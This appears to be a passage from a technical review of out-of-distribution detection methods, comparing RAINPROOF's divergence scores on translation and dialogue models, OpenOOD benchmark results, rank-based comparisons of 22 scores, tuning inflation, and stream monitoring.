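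| Order α | Divergence from uniform, remainder on one token | Divergence from uniform, remainder spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 10.64 | 4.52 |
| 1 (KL) | 10.76 | 10.66 |
| 2 | 10.80 | 10.80 |

The tail of the distribution has no visible effect on the score at α = 2, but it almost entirely determines the score at α = 0.1. At α = 0, the score would only count the tokens with non-zero probability, and since the softmax gives every token some probability, all inputs would get the same score.

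Darrin and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 and a temperature of 2, which enlarges the tail further. In the spread output, T = 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.99 to 0.04. With ten classes and the same even spread, the top probability would fall only to 0.77. A temperature that is mild for an image classifier can therefore flatten a generator's output almost completely. A user who receives only the 20 most likely tokens cannot compute such a score, because most of it comes from the missing tokens.

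#### Which direction signals an unfamiliar text

RAINPROOF flags texts whose softmax outputs are far from uniform, which treats confident writing as suspicious. However, Darrin and colleagues define AUROC as the probability that an in-distribution text scores higher than an out-of-distribution one, which implies the opposite rule. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) treats a large distance as a sign of confidence and reverses the score to measure uncertainty.

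Either direction could be right for a given model. When Darrin and colleagues gave Catalan sentences to a Spanish-to-English translator, it copied some of them word for word, and a model may well be confident when it copies. A developer would need some OOD texts to check the direction, although the method is meant to work without any.

### Comparing a text with stored texts

The second version of RAINPROOF replaces the uniform distribution with a set of reference distributions:

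1. Run the generator on many in-distribution inputs. For each one, average the softmax outputs of all the steps into a single distribution and store it.
2. For a new input, average its softmax outputs in the same way.
3. Compute the Rényi divergence or Fisher-Rao distance from every stored distribution to the new one, with the stored one as the first argument.
4. Keep the smallest value, and flag the input if it is above the threshold.

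Storing every step separately would take far more memory and many more comparisons. In tests on dialogue, storing more than about 1,200 texts made little difference.

Averaging the distributions discards the order of the steps and the model's certainty at each one. Suppose a generator gives "red" a probability of 1 at one step and "car" a probability of 1 at the next. The average gives each word 0.5. A generator that gives each word 0.5 at both steps has the same average, so the stored version cannot separate the two cases. The uniform version can, because it measures each step before averaging. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with hidden features, using a constructed example in which normal and OOD sequences contain quite different tokens but have the same average.

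#### The best order is close to a reversed KL divergence

Darrin and colleagues found that orders near 0 worked best with stored texts. Their detailed results for two sets of OOD conversations, given as AUROCs in percent, show how much detection depends on the measure.

| OOD conversations | KL | Fisher-Rao | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELD (several speakers) | 67 | 75 | 85 |
| DyDA (everyday topics) | 61 | 75 | 91 |

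Fisher-Rao ranks texts the same way as the Rényi divergence of order ½, and KL is the limit at order 1, so the results improve as the order falls. By the identity from van Erven and Harremoës, a Rényi divergence of order near 0 with the stored text first ranks texts like one of order near 1 with the new text first. The latter is close to KL with the new text first, which is KL matching with stored texts in place of class templates.

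The direction of the KL divergence matters because of rare words. Suppose a medical term has an average probability of 0.01 in a new text and 10⁻⁸ in a stored one. The term adds 0.14 to the divergence if the new text comes first, but practically nothing if the stored text does. A detector of unfamiliar vocabulary therefore needs the new text first.

### Results on translation and dialogue

For translation, Darrin and colleagues used small public models from the Helsinki group, each trained for one pair of languages. The in-distribution texts were everyday sentences or news. They tested three kinds of change:

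- Language: a translator receives the wrong language, such as Catalan or Portuguese instead of Spanish, or Afrikaans instead of Dutch.
- Domain: the language is right, but the text comes from medical documents or the European Parliament.
- Dialogue: a chatbot trained on customer requests receives other kinds of conversation.

They also asked BLOOMZ, a general instruction-following model, to translate several languages into English. German served as the OOD language because BLOOMZ had not been specifically trained on it. The table gives AUROCs in percent. MSP and energy are averaged over the steps, and COMET QE is a separate model that estimates translation quality. The Mahalanobis score is computed from the hidden features of the input text.

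| Score | Language | Domain | Dialogue | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi to uniform | 95 | 85 | 79 | 58 |
| Fisher-Rao to uniform | 93 | 81 | 76 | 50 |
| MSP | 87 | 79 | 66 | 59 |
| Energy | 89 | 79 | 65 | 51 |
| Likelihood of the text | 78 | 73 | 65 | 54 |
| COMET QE | 71 | 73 | – | – |
| Rényi to stored texts | 88 | 86 | 86 | 71 |
| Fisher-Rao to stored texts | 88 | 81 | 76 | 70 |
| Mahalanobis | 92 | 78 | 84 | 66 |

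The distances outperform MSP by a much wider margin on the specialised models than on most image classifiers. The gain is largest for closely related languages. The Rényi score to uniform reached 91% on Catalan and 95% on Portuguese, against 73% and 74% for MSP. When the German translator received Dutch, both scores were at least 98%.

Even so, false alarms remain common. When set to catch 95% of OOD texts, the score based on Rényi divergence from the uniform distribution also rejects 25% of normal texts when the OOD texts differ in language, and 62% when they differ in domain. For dialogue, the version that uses stored texts rejects 52% of normal texts.

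The uniform reference loses its advantage over MSP on BLOOMZ. Using stored texts still helps, though the AUROC is a modest 71%. Unfamiliar text is harder to define for a general model because the model has seen so many kinds of text. Of the models tested, BLOOMZ is the closest to today's assistants.

RAINPROOF failed on NLLB, a translation model for a very large number of languages. Darrin and colleagues gave NLLB the wrong source-language setting and tried to detect the mismatch. Likelihood reached 80% and MSP 71%, while the Rényi and Fisher-Rao distances to the uniform distribution reached 57% and 50%. Darrin and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the inputs weren't really OOD because NLLB was trained on the languages, but a user would still want to catch the mistake.

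#### The comparison with hidden states

RAINPROOF often beats the Mahalanobis score while using only the model's outputs. However, this version of the Mahalanobis score is a weak example of white-box detection because it fits one Gaussian to the features of all normal texts. It uses a single Gaussian because a generator has no small set of classes that could each have their own. Darrin and colleagues show that the features form several clusters.

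Ren and colleagues improved the score by subtracting the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of texts. For their BBC summariser, this raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles from 65% to 83% using the input's features. The AUROC reached 96% with the generated summary's features. RAINPROOF's results therefore don't show that token distributions contain more useful information than hidden states.

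The simpler scores were faster to compute. MSP took 0.1 milliseconds, the Rényi score to uniform about 2 milliseconds, the Mahalanobis score about 3, and the comparison with stored texts about 90.

### Unfamiliar texts and bad translations

A model can translate OOD texts almost as well as normal ones. Darrin and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a human one from 0 to 100. Under language changes, the average BLEU was 60.5 on normal texts and 18.3 on OOD texts. Under domain changes, it was 46.9 and 43.3, respectively. The German translator did better on OOD medical documents (52.2) than on the in-distribution news (34.1).

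They therefore argue for judging a detector by the quality of what it accepts. They set each threshold to reject about 20% of normal texts and measured BLEU on the rest.

| Detector | OOD texts removed | BLEU, normal texts kept | BLEU, OOD texts kept | BLEU, all texts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.7 | 30.8 | 48.1 |
| Rényi to uniform | 62% | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Fisher-Rao to uniform | 46% | 57.1 | 34.7 | 54.9 |
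| Likelihood | 44% | 58.1 | 35.0 | 55.3 |
| Rényi to stored texts | 60% | 53.9 | 31.1 | 51.0 |

Comparing a text with stored texts removes many OOD inputs but hardly improves quality. Under domain changes, this method removed 63% of the OOD inputs, but the BLEU of the remaining ones fell from 43.3 to 37.4, so it was removing inputs that had been translated well. MSP lowered quality on both normal and OOD texts.

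The Rényi score to uniform removes the most OOD texts and leaves the best OOD translations. But plain likelihood gives slightly better overall quality, which weakens the case for RAINPROOF under the test its inventors propose. The comparison isn't quite even, because they gave the translation model extra training for the likelihood baseline.

Judging by quality makes sense if the purpose is to avoid bad output, but it suits other purposes less well. A company may want its booking chatbot to refuse medical questions even when the answers would be fluent. Quality also has to be measurable, and BLEU requires a human translation of every test sentence. Ren and colleagues distinguish output quality from whether an input is OOD, but combine measures of both. They found that perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own tokens low probability, predicted quality reasonably well on familiar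 inputs. Once the inputs changed, perplexity combined with an OOD score from hidden features predicted quality much better than perplexity alone.

### Tests from 2026

Hofmann and colleagues compared perplexity and entropy with detectors that use hidden features, testing them on a summariser trained on BBC articles and an English-to-French translator. Entropy averaged over tokens ranks texts in the reverse of the order that RAINPROOF's uniform version would give with KL. Their own detector, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to emphasise instead of weighting them all equally. The table gives average AUROCs in percent, and the last three scores use features of the generated text.

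| Score | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| Entropy | 79.3 | 69.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Nearest stored features | 88.5 | 74.4 |
| AP-OOD | 96.4 | 77.4 |

The output scores are competitive on translation but clearly worse on summarisation. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable outputs. An article has many good summaries, which may begin with different words, so entropy is high even on normal inputs. A source sentence constrains its translation much more tightly. Photographs that contain several objects cause a similar problem for image classifiers, but in open-ended writing the problem arises at a large share of the generation steps.

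Dependence between steps causes the reverse error. Both groups found that perplexity had an AUROC of about 42% on CNN and Daily Mail articles. This is below chance, so the summariser was, if anything, more confident on them than on BBC articles. This may be partly due to a stock phrase. Once the model has written "All images are", the last word is easy to predict, which raises the model's average confidence over the steps.

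Whether OOD texts have higher or lower perplexity than in-distribution texts can also differ between similar models. Two groups each trained a Transformer on the same English–French collection and tested it on texts about information technology. Perplexity had an AUROC of 34% for Ren and colleagues and 91% for Hofmann and colleagues. One clear difference is the length of training, 2 million steps against 100,000, but neither group isolated the cause. These results make it unsafe to assume that OOD texts always produce spread-out outputs or always produce concentrated ones.

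Agnimo and colleagues tested RAINPROOF's Rényi and Fisher-Rao scores, at the recommended settings, on a different problem: detecting hallucinations, or unsupported statements by a model. They used Mistral 7B and two Llama 2 models on four tasks, including answering factual questions and refusing questions about things that don't exist. The two scores' AUROCs, averaged over the models, were between 45% and 55% on every task. The total probability of the answer reached 56% to 71%, and the number of tokens in the answer reached 49% to 70%.

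A model can hallucinate an answer to a familiar question, so these results do not contradict RAINPROOF's results on OOD inputs. But they limit the claim about output quality, because a score that selected better translations was nearly useless for finding unsupported answers. Mahalanobis scores on hidden states did no better, ranking among the five worst estimators in 10 of 12 task-model combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not look unusual in the hidden features, because the model generates it in the same way as a correct one.

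## Comparisons of many detectors on shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark fixes the networks, the OOD datasets and the tuning data in advance, so a detector's inventors cannot choose conditions that suit it. OpenOOD and a later comparison of 22 scores cover most of the output scores discussed so far, but neither includes IGEOOD, so they provide only indirect evidence on the Fisher-Rao distance.

### How OpenOOD tests detectors

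Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-1K they used pretrained networks, mainly a ResNet-50. Every detector scores the same images with the same networks.

Several of their choices make the tests harder or fairer than earlier ones. They use Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD data for both CIFAR datasets, after removing 1,203 images that overlap with CIFAR. They exclude resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because artefacts in those images make detection trivial. For ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD data are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked images. They tune detectors with adjustable settings on separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not appear in the OOD test data.

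GEN is missing from the original tables, but *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reprints the benchmark's later results, which include it. The paper adds its own detector, which records the range of each hidden feature over groups of similar training images and counts how many features of a new input fall outside those ranges. The table gives AUROCs in percent. ASH removes small activations from a hidden layer and adjusts the rest before computing a score.

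| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| KL matching | 79.2 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 76.6 | 87.6 |
| GEN | 88.2 | 91.4 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 89.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
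| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Bounding boxes | 90.7 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 95.1 |

GEN beats MSP in every column. Its 4.5-point gain on far-OOD data for ImageNet is close to the 4.2 points that Liu, Lochman and Zach reported in their main test. The gain is only 0.8 points on near-OOD data and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. GEN is therefore a safe replacement for MSP on these networks, but it helps little when the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes.

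The feature-based detectors have the highest far-OOD results, but the best one depends on the dataset. KNN does well on CIFAR-10 but falls 4.9 points below MSP on near-OOD data for ImageNet, while ASH does poorly on CIFAR-10 and beats MSP on ImageNet. SCALE, a later method that builds on ASH, has the highest ImageNet results, with 81.4% on near-OOD data and 96.5% on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins across the benchmarks.

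The bounding-box detector also uses the softmax output, though not as a distance. It computes a count for each class and averages the counts, weighted by the class probabilities. On ImageNet, this gives AUROCs of 78.6% and 95.1%, compared with 75.5% and 91.8% when the detector uses only the predicted class. Including the probabilities of the other classes can thus improve a feature-based score.

### Where OpenOOD disagrees with the inventors

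GradNorm's results differ the most between studies. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it had the best average results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but in OpenOOD its CIFAR-10 AUROCs are close to chance, at 54.9% on near-OOD data and 57.6% on far-OOD data. Since GradNorm is almost MSP multiplied by the feature norm, and MSP reaches about 90%, the feature norm probably cancels most of the useful information in the output.

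ODIN also does worse in OpenOOD than in the tests by Gomes and colleagues, where it clearly beat MSP in average TNR. For CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 5.2 points below MSP's on near-OOD data and 2.8 points below on far-OOD data. For ImageNet, it is 1.3 points below MSP's on near-OOD data and 4.2 points above on far-OOD data.

Temperature alone has only a small effect on AUROC, as in the tests by Gomes and colleagues. In OpenOOD, MSP with a calibrated temperature improves on plain MSP by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 to 2.3 points on ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

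Combining Mahalanobis scores from several layers gave an average AUROC of 92.8% in tests by Gomes and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD's version averages 60.4% on near-OOD data and 73.9% on far-OOD data, well below the version that uses one layer. Its AUROC is 99.2% on handwritten digits but only 52.5% on scenes from Places365. An average over OOD datasets can therefore depend heavily on how many of them differ from the training images in simple ways, such as colour or texture.

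These tables omit WOOD but include outlier exposure, which also trains the classifier on auxiliary OOD images. Zhang and colleagues kept the classes of those images separate from the test classes. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reached 94.8% on near-OOD data, higher than every other detector in the table. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 1.5 points higher than MSP on near-OOD data and 1.1 points lower on far-OOD data. These results support the earlier explanation that WOOD's strong CIFAR results come from training on OOD images rather than from the Wasserstein distance, and suggest the benefit may shrink with more classes.

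### KL matching improves as classes are added

KL matching does much worse than MSP on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on ImageNet-1K. Its inventors tested it only on networks with hundreds of classes, so the CIFAR results do not contradict theirs. The table shows the difference in AUROC between KL matching and MSP, in percentage points.

| Training data | Classes | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
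| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −8.8 | −8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | −2.6 | −1.6 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | +0.6 | +2.4 |

Two effects could produce this pattern. With more classes, the templates usually lie farther from the corners of the simplex and can record which classes share probability. When there are few classes, the average output can represent a typical output poorly. For example, suppose a template for ten classes has 0.96 on its own class and spreads the other 0.04 evenly. An output with probability 1 on that class has a KL divergence of 0.041 from the template. An output with 0.90 on the class and 0.10 spread evenly has a divergence of 0.034, so the detector treats it as more normal.

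This is a serious fault on CIFAR-10, where a well-trained network gives nearly certain outputs for most normal images. A few uncertain images pull the template away from the corner, so mildly uncertain OOD images can lie closer to the template than most normal images do. The false positive rates fit this explanation. To catch 95% of near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, KL matching rejects 88% of normal images, compared with 48% for MSP.

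KL matching may also perform poorly because its templates are estimated from too few images. OpenOOD estimates them on validation images, and it has only 1,000 for CIFAR-100 (about ten per class) and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K (about five per class). More held-out images might improve the results. CIFAR-10 has about 100 per class, however, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the failure there.

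### The effect of the network and the training run

Changing the network can alter the results more than changing the score. The next table gives AUROCs, in percent, that Yahiaoui and colleagues reprint for two transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

| Score | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
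|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| KL matching | 74.4 | 87.7 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| GEN | 76.3 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| Energy | 62.4 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.1 | 92.6 | 78.3 | 92.3 |
| ASH | 53.2 | 51.6 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| Bounding boxes | 82.3 | 92.0 | 83.0 | 93.0 |

ASH, one of the best detectors on the ResNet-50, is near or below chance on both transformers. GEN still outperforms MSP, and KL matching stays within about 2 points of MSP. Energy drops far below MSP, which means that the overall level of the logits makes detection worse on these networks, so a user who sees only probabilities loses nothing here by being unable to compute energy.

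Even two networks with the same architecture can give opposite results. In the test by Liu, Lochman and Zach, energy was the best score on a ViT-B/16, averaging 94.9% AUROC, but on OpenOOD's ViT-B/16 it averages 79.0% on far-OOD data. The OOD sets differ slightly, but the gap is similar on iNaturalist alone, where energy reaches 79.3% in OpenOOD and 97.9% in the results summarised from Nguyen and colleagues. The most likely reason is that the two networks have different weights, since training determines the level of the logits only indirectly.

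A much larger test by Krumpl and colleagues, as summarised by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, supports this. It compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best for all of them. The average detection AUROC rose with classification accuracy at first, then fell slightly for training methods that reach high accuracy through strong regularisation.

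Changing the training images can also help more than changing the output score. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 76.0% to 77.5%, nearly twice the gain from replacing MSP with GEN on the original network. Unlike GEN, AugMix requires retraining the classifier.

The random seed affects error rates at a fixed threshold more than average AUROC. Across OpenOOD's three CIFAR-10 networks, the near-OOD AUROCs of MSP, GEN and energy had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points. With handwritten digits as the OOD data, energy's false positive rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Gomes and colleagues saw a similarly large spread in TNR when they retrained their DenseNet. OpenOOD uses only one ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so its small differences between scores there are not tested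 across seeds.

### Ranking 22 scores

Averages can also depend too much on one dataset, as KL matching's average did on the computer-generated blobs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by comparing ranks, so a score that is best by 20 points on one dataset gets the same rank as one that is best by 0.2.

They tested 22 scores on two main architectures, a VGG-13 convolutional network and a fine-tuned Vision Transformer. The training data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They trained each combination of architecture and training method with five random seeds. They used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how closely each OOD dataset resembled the training data, then sorted the datasets into near, middle and far groups.

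They measure success by AURC and AUGRC rather than AUROC. Suppose a system accepts inputs one by one, from most to least confident, and count an accepted input as a failure if it is OOD or the prediction is wrong. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the share of accepted inputs that are failures, averaged over all points in this process. AUGRC is the same average with accepted failures counted as a share of all inputs. Lower values are better for both.

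The ranking then has three steps:

1. Rank the scores separately for each combination of OOD dataset, training data, training method and measure.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Compare the scores in pairs, and find the groups that contain the best score and have no significant difference between any two members.

The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in these top groups.

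| Inputs to detect | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified in-distribution inputs | MSP, GEN, learned confidence | MSP, GEN |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | No consistent leader |
| Middle group | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM measures the angle between an input's features and the class averages, fDBD measures how far the features lie from the decision boundaries, and NNGuide uses nearby stored features. The reconstruction and residual scores measure how much of the feature vector falls outside the directions that explain most of the variation in training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier count pNML among the scores computed from the output.

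The first row agrees with the earlier evidence that MSP is good at catching errors. Scores based on the softmax output do less well at detecting OOD inputs. The five entropies tested all, in effect, measure distance from the uniform distribution. On VGG-13, none of them was among the most consistent leaders for OOD inputs. On the Vision Transformer, guessing entropy (the expected number of guesses needed to name the class) reached the top group for Tiny ImageNet with far-OOD data.

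The test includes no scores based on class templates, so it cannot show whether KL matching would have reached a top group. Absence from a top group is also weak evidence that a score is worse, because the pairwise tests do not correct for the number of comparisons. With a correction, every top group would keep its members and might gain others. The OOD data also include resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD leaves out because of their artefacts.

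#### Predicting which score will work

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the change in which detectors rank highest to neural collapse. In a strongly collapsed network, the features of each class gather around one point, and these points line up with the weights of the last layer. Their VGG-13 networks were close to this state, while their transformers were far from it. Scores that compare features with class averages or decision boundaries did better on the more collapsed networks.

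They then trained a model that uses eight measures of collapse to choose a shortlist of scores for a new network, without OOD data for that network. After training on VGG-13 networks, the model worked well on ResNet-18 networks. The gap between the best score on its shortlist and the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for CTM, the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. A user with a new type of network therefore still lacks a reliable way to choose a detector in advance.

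### What tuning on OOD data adds

Many detectors use OOD images to set a temperature or a group of weights. Researchers usually fit the detector on some images from an OOD dataset and test it on others from the same dataset. This can show that the detector has not memorised individual images, but it may still have learned to recognise that dataset.

Lee and Kang measure this by fitting each detector in two ways. In the usual test, they fit it with half of the images from the OOD dataset they then test it on. In the held-out test, the OOD images used for fitting come only from other datasets. Both tests use the same in-distribution images for fitting and the same images for scoring, so the difference in AUROC, which they call inflation, measures the advantage of fitting on images from the test dataset.

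They used 11 public ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures, each trained with three seeds. Their starting point, VarRatio, has nothing to tune and compares the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class with the variance of distances to all classes. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

| What the fit adjusts | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, held out |
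|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant, set on a designated validation dataset | 89.4 | 89.4 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| One constant, set on the test dataset | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| Weights for all hidden features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

In the usual test, a linear fit on all the hidden features scores 9.78 AUROC points above VarRatio on ImageNet, but the gain shrinks to 2.52 points when the OOD dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100, the fit raises AUROC by 13.67 points in the usual test but lowers it by 6.14 points in the held-out test.

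#### Why recognising the dataset inflates the result

A linear detector measures how far an input's features lie along one direction. Let Δ be the displacement from the average in-distribution features to the average features of the test OOD dataset, in units that account for the spread of the features. The best direction for that dataset is along Δ, and the separation between the two groups is then the length of Δ. A detector fitted on other OOD datasets points along their average displacement instead. If θ is the angle between the two directions, the separation is only |Δ| cos θ, so

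inflation in separation = |Δ| (1 − cos θ)

For example, suppose |Δ| is 2 and the two groups have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread. The usual test then gives an AUROC of 92%, while the held-out AUROC is 90% if cos θ is 0.91 and 72% if cos θ is 0.42. Lee and Kang measured an average cosine of 0.91 when the inputs to the fit were permutation-invariant summaries, which do not show which class is near, and 0.42 when the inputs did show it. Across their ImageNet experiments, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

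A direct test supports the role of class identity. The test fitted weights to the distances from all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the same numbers but removes the class labels. On ImageNet, inflation was 8.3 points with the labels and 3.1 without them. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 points with them and 6.8 without.

This matters for Rel-U, the misclassification detector that learns a weight for every pair of classes. If a developer trained those weights on OOD images, the weights could easily end up reflecting which classes one OOD dataset tends to resemble. The concern does not apply to class templates, which use class identity but need no OOD data.

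#### Temperatures and layer weights

Tuning a single temperature is much less risky. Gomes and colleagues chose IGEOOD's temperature on iSUN and tested on eight other datasets, which resembles using the designated validation dataset in the table. That procedure did not inflate results for the constant that Lee and Kang studied, though their constant combined two feature distances and was not a temperature. A fair choice can also bring little benefit, since their tuned constant improved on VarRatio by only 0.3 points on ImageNet and did slightly worse on CIFAR-100.

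Similarity between the tuning and test data is still a concern, since IGEOOD uses scenes in both. OpenOOD has a related weakness because it takes validation images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images. The shared sources probably do little harm when a detector has only one constant to set, but they could give a detector with many weights an unfair advantage.

The white-box results for IGEOOD+ are more doubtful because Gomes and colleagues fitted it on images from the same OOD dataset they used for testing. IGEOOD+ would probably lose much of its advantage over IGEOOD on a new kind of OOD input. The size of that loss is hard to predict from Lee and Kang's experiments, which used other scores and measured AUROC.

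The inflation fell as Lee and Kang added OOD datasets to the tuning data, and it was still falling when they had no more to add. Their conclusions rest on two benchmarks and two kinds of fit, a regularised linear one and a small neural network.

### Combining scores and watching a stream

Since no score performs best on every benchmark, a developer may prefer to combine several. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind IGEOOD, does this without OOD examples. It replaces each score with its percentile among in-distribution inputs. If only 3% of those inputs have a lower confidence score, the new value is 0.03. Standard statistical methods can then combine the values from different scores into one. The main experiments combine 14 scores.

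Percentiles remove differences in scale, which are large for distances. The KL divergence is unbounded while the Fisher-Rao distance is at most π, so KL could dominate a plain average in almost every case. Percentiles depend only on order, so the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances to one reference become identical, and adding both would count the same evidence twice. Dadalto and colleagues therefore correct for correlation between scores, which is important when many of them come from the same softmax output.

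They also adapt these scores to detect a change in a stream of inputs. The detector compares the scores in a recent window with those in a reference window of normal inputs, rather than judging each input separately. It measures the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A large gap in either direction counts as a change, so the developer does not need to know whether OOD inputs produce higher or lower scores. That would remove the uncertainty about direction that affects RAINPROOF on text.

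A window of inputs can reveal a change even when the detector often misses single out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Suppose a score accepts 95% of normal inputs and 40% of OOD inputs, so their cumulative score distributions differ by 0.55 at the threshold. If 20% of a window is OOD, the expected gap there is 0.11. With a very large reference window, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.136 in 5% of windows of 100 inputs, and above about 0.043 in 5% of windows of 1,000. A test at this 5% level would therefore usually detect the change with 1,000 inputs but often miss it with 100.

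The scores can change without the classifier becoming less accurate. Dadalto and colleagues point out that mild image corruption can alter the inputs without affecting the predictions. A useful monitor should raise an alarm mainly when performance falls, but a window of softmax outputs without labels is not enough to confirm a fall.

### Medical images and live use

Results on medical images also depend on what the detector has to catch. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based scores perform best on OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark for OOD detection in medical imaging. They cite a 2023 study by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure in medical image classification. Both findings can hold because MSP is good at catching ordinary errors, and features can carry information about unfamiliar images that the output lacks.

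OpenOOD, the ranking of 22 scores and the held-out tests all use fixed collections of images, and Dadalto and colleagues create the shifts they try to detect, so no experiment in this section tests a detector in live use. Zhang and colleagues come a little closer to real conditions by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the normal test images. Every current method did much worse on this version of the task, because detectors often reject images they should accept, such as a blurred picture of a dog.

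OOD inputs may also be rarer in live use than in benchmarks. AUROC does not depend on their share, but the number of false alarms does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution and a developer wants to catch 95 of them. At the false positive rates that OpenOOD reports for far-OOD data on the ImageNet ResNet-50, MSP would also reject about 5,090 normal inputs and GEN about 3,530. Even with GEN, about 97% of the rejected inputs would be normal.
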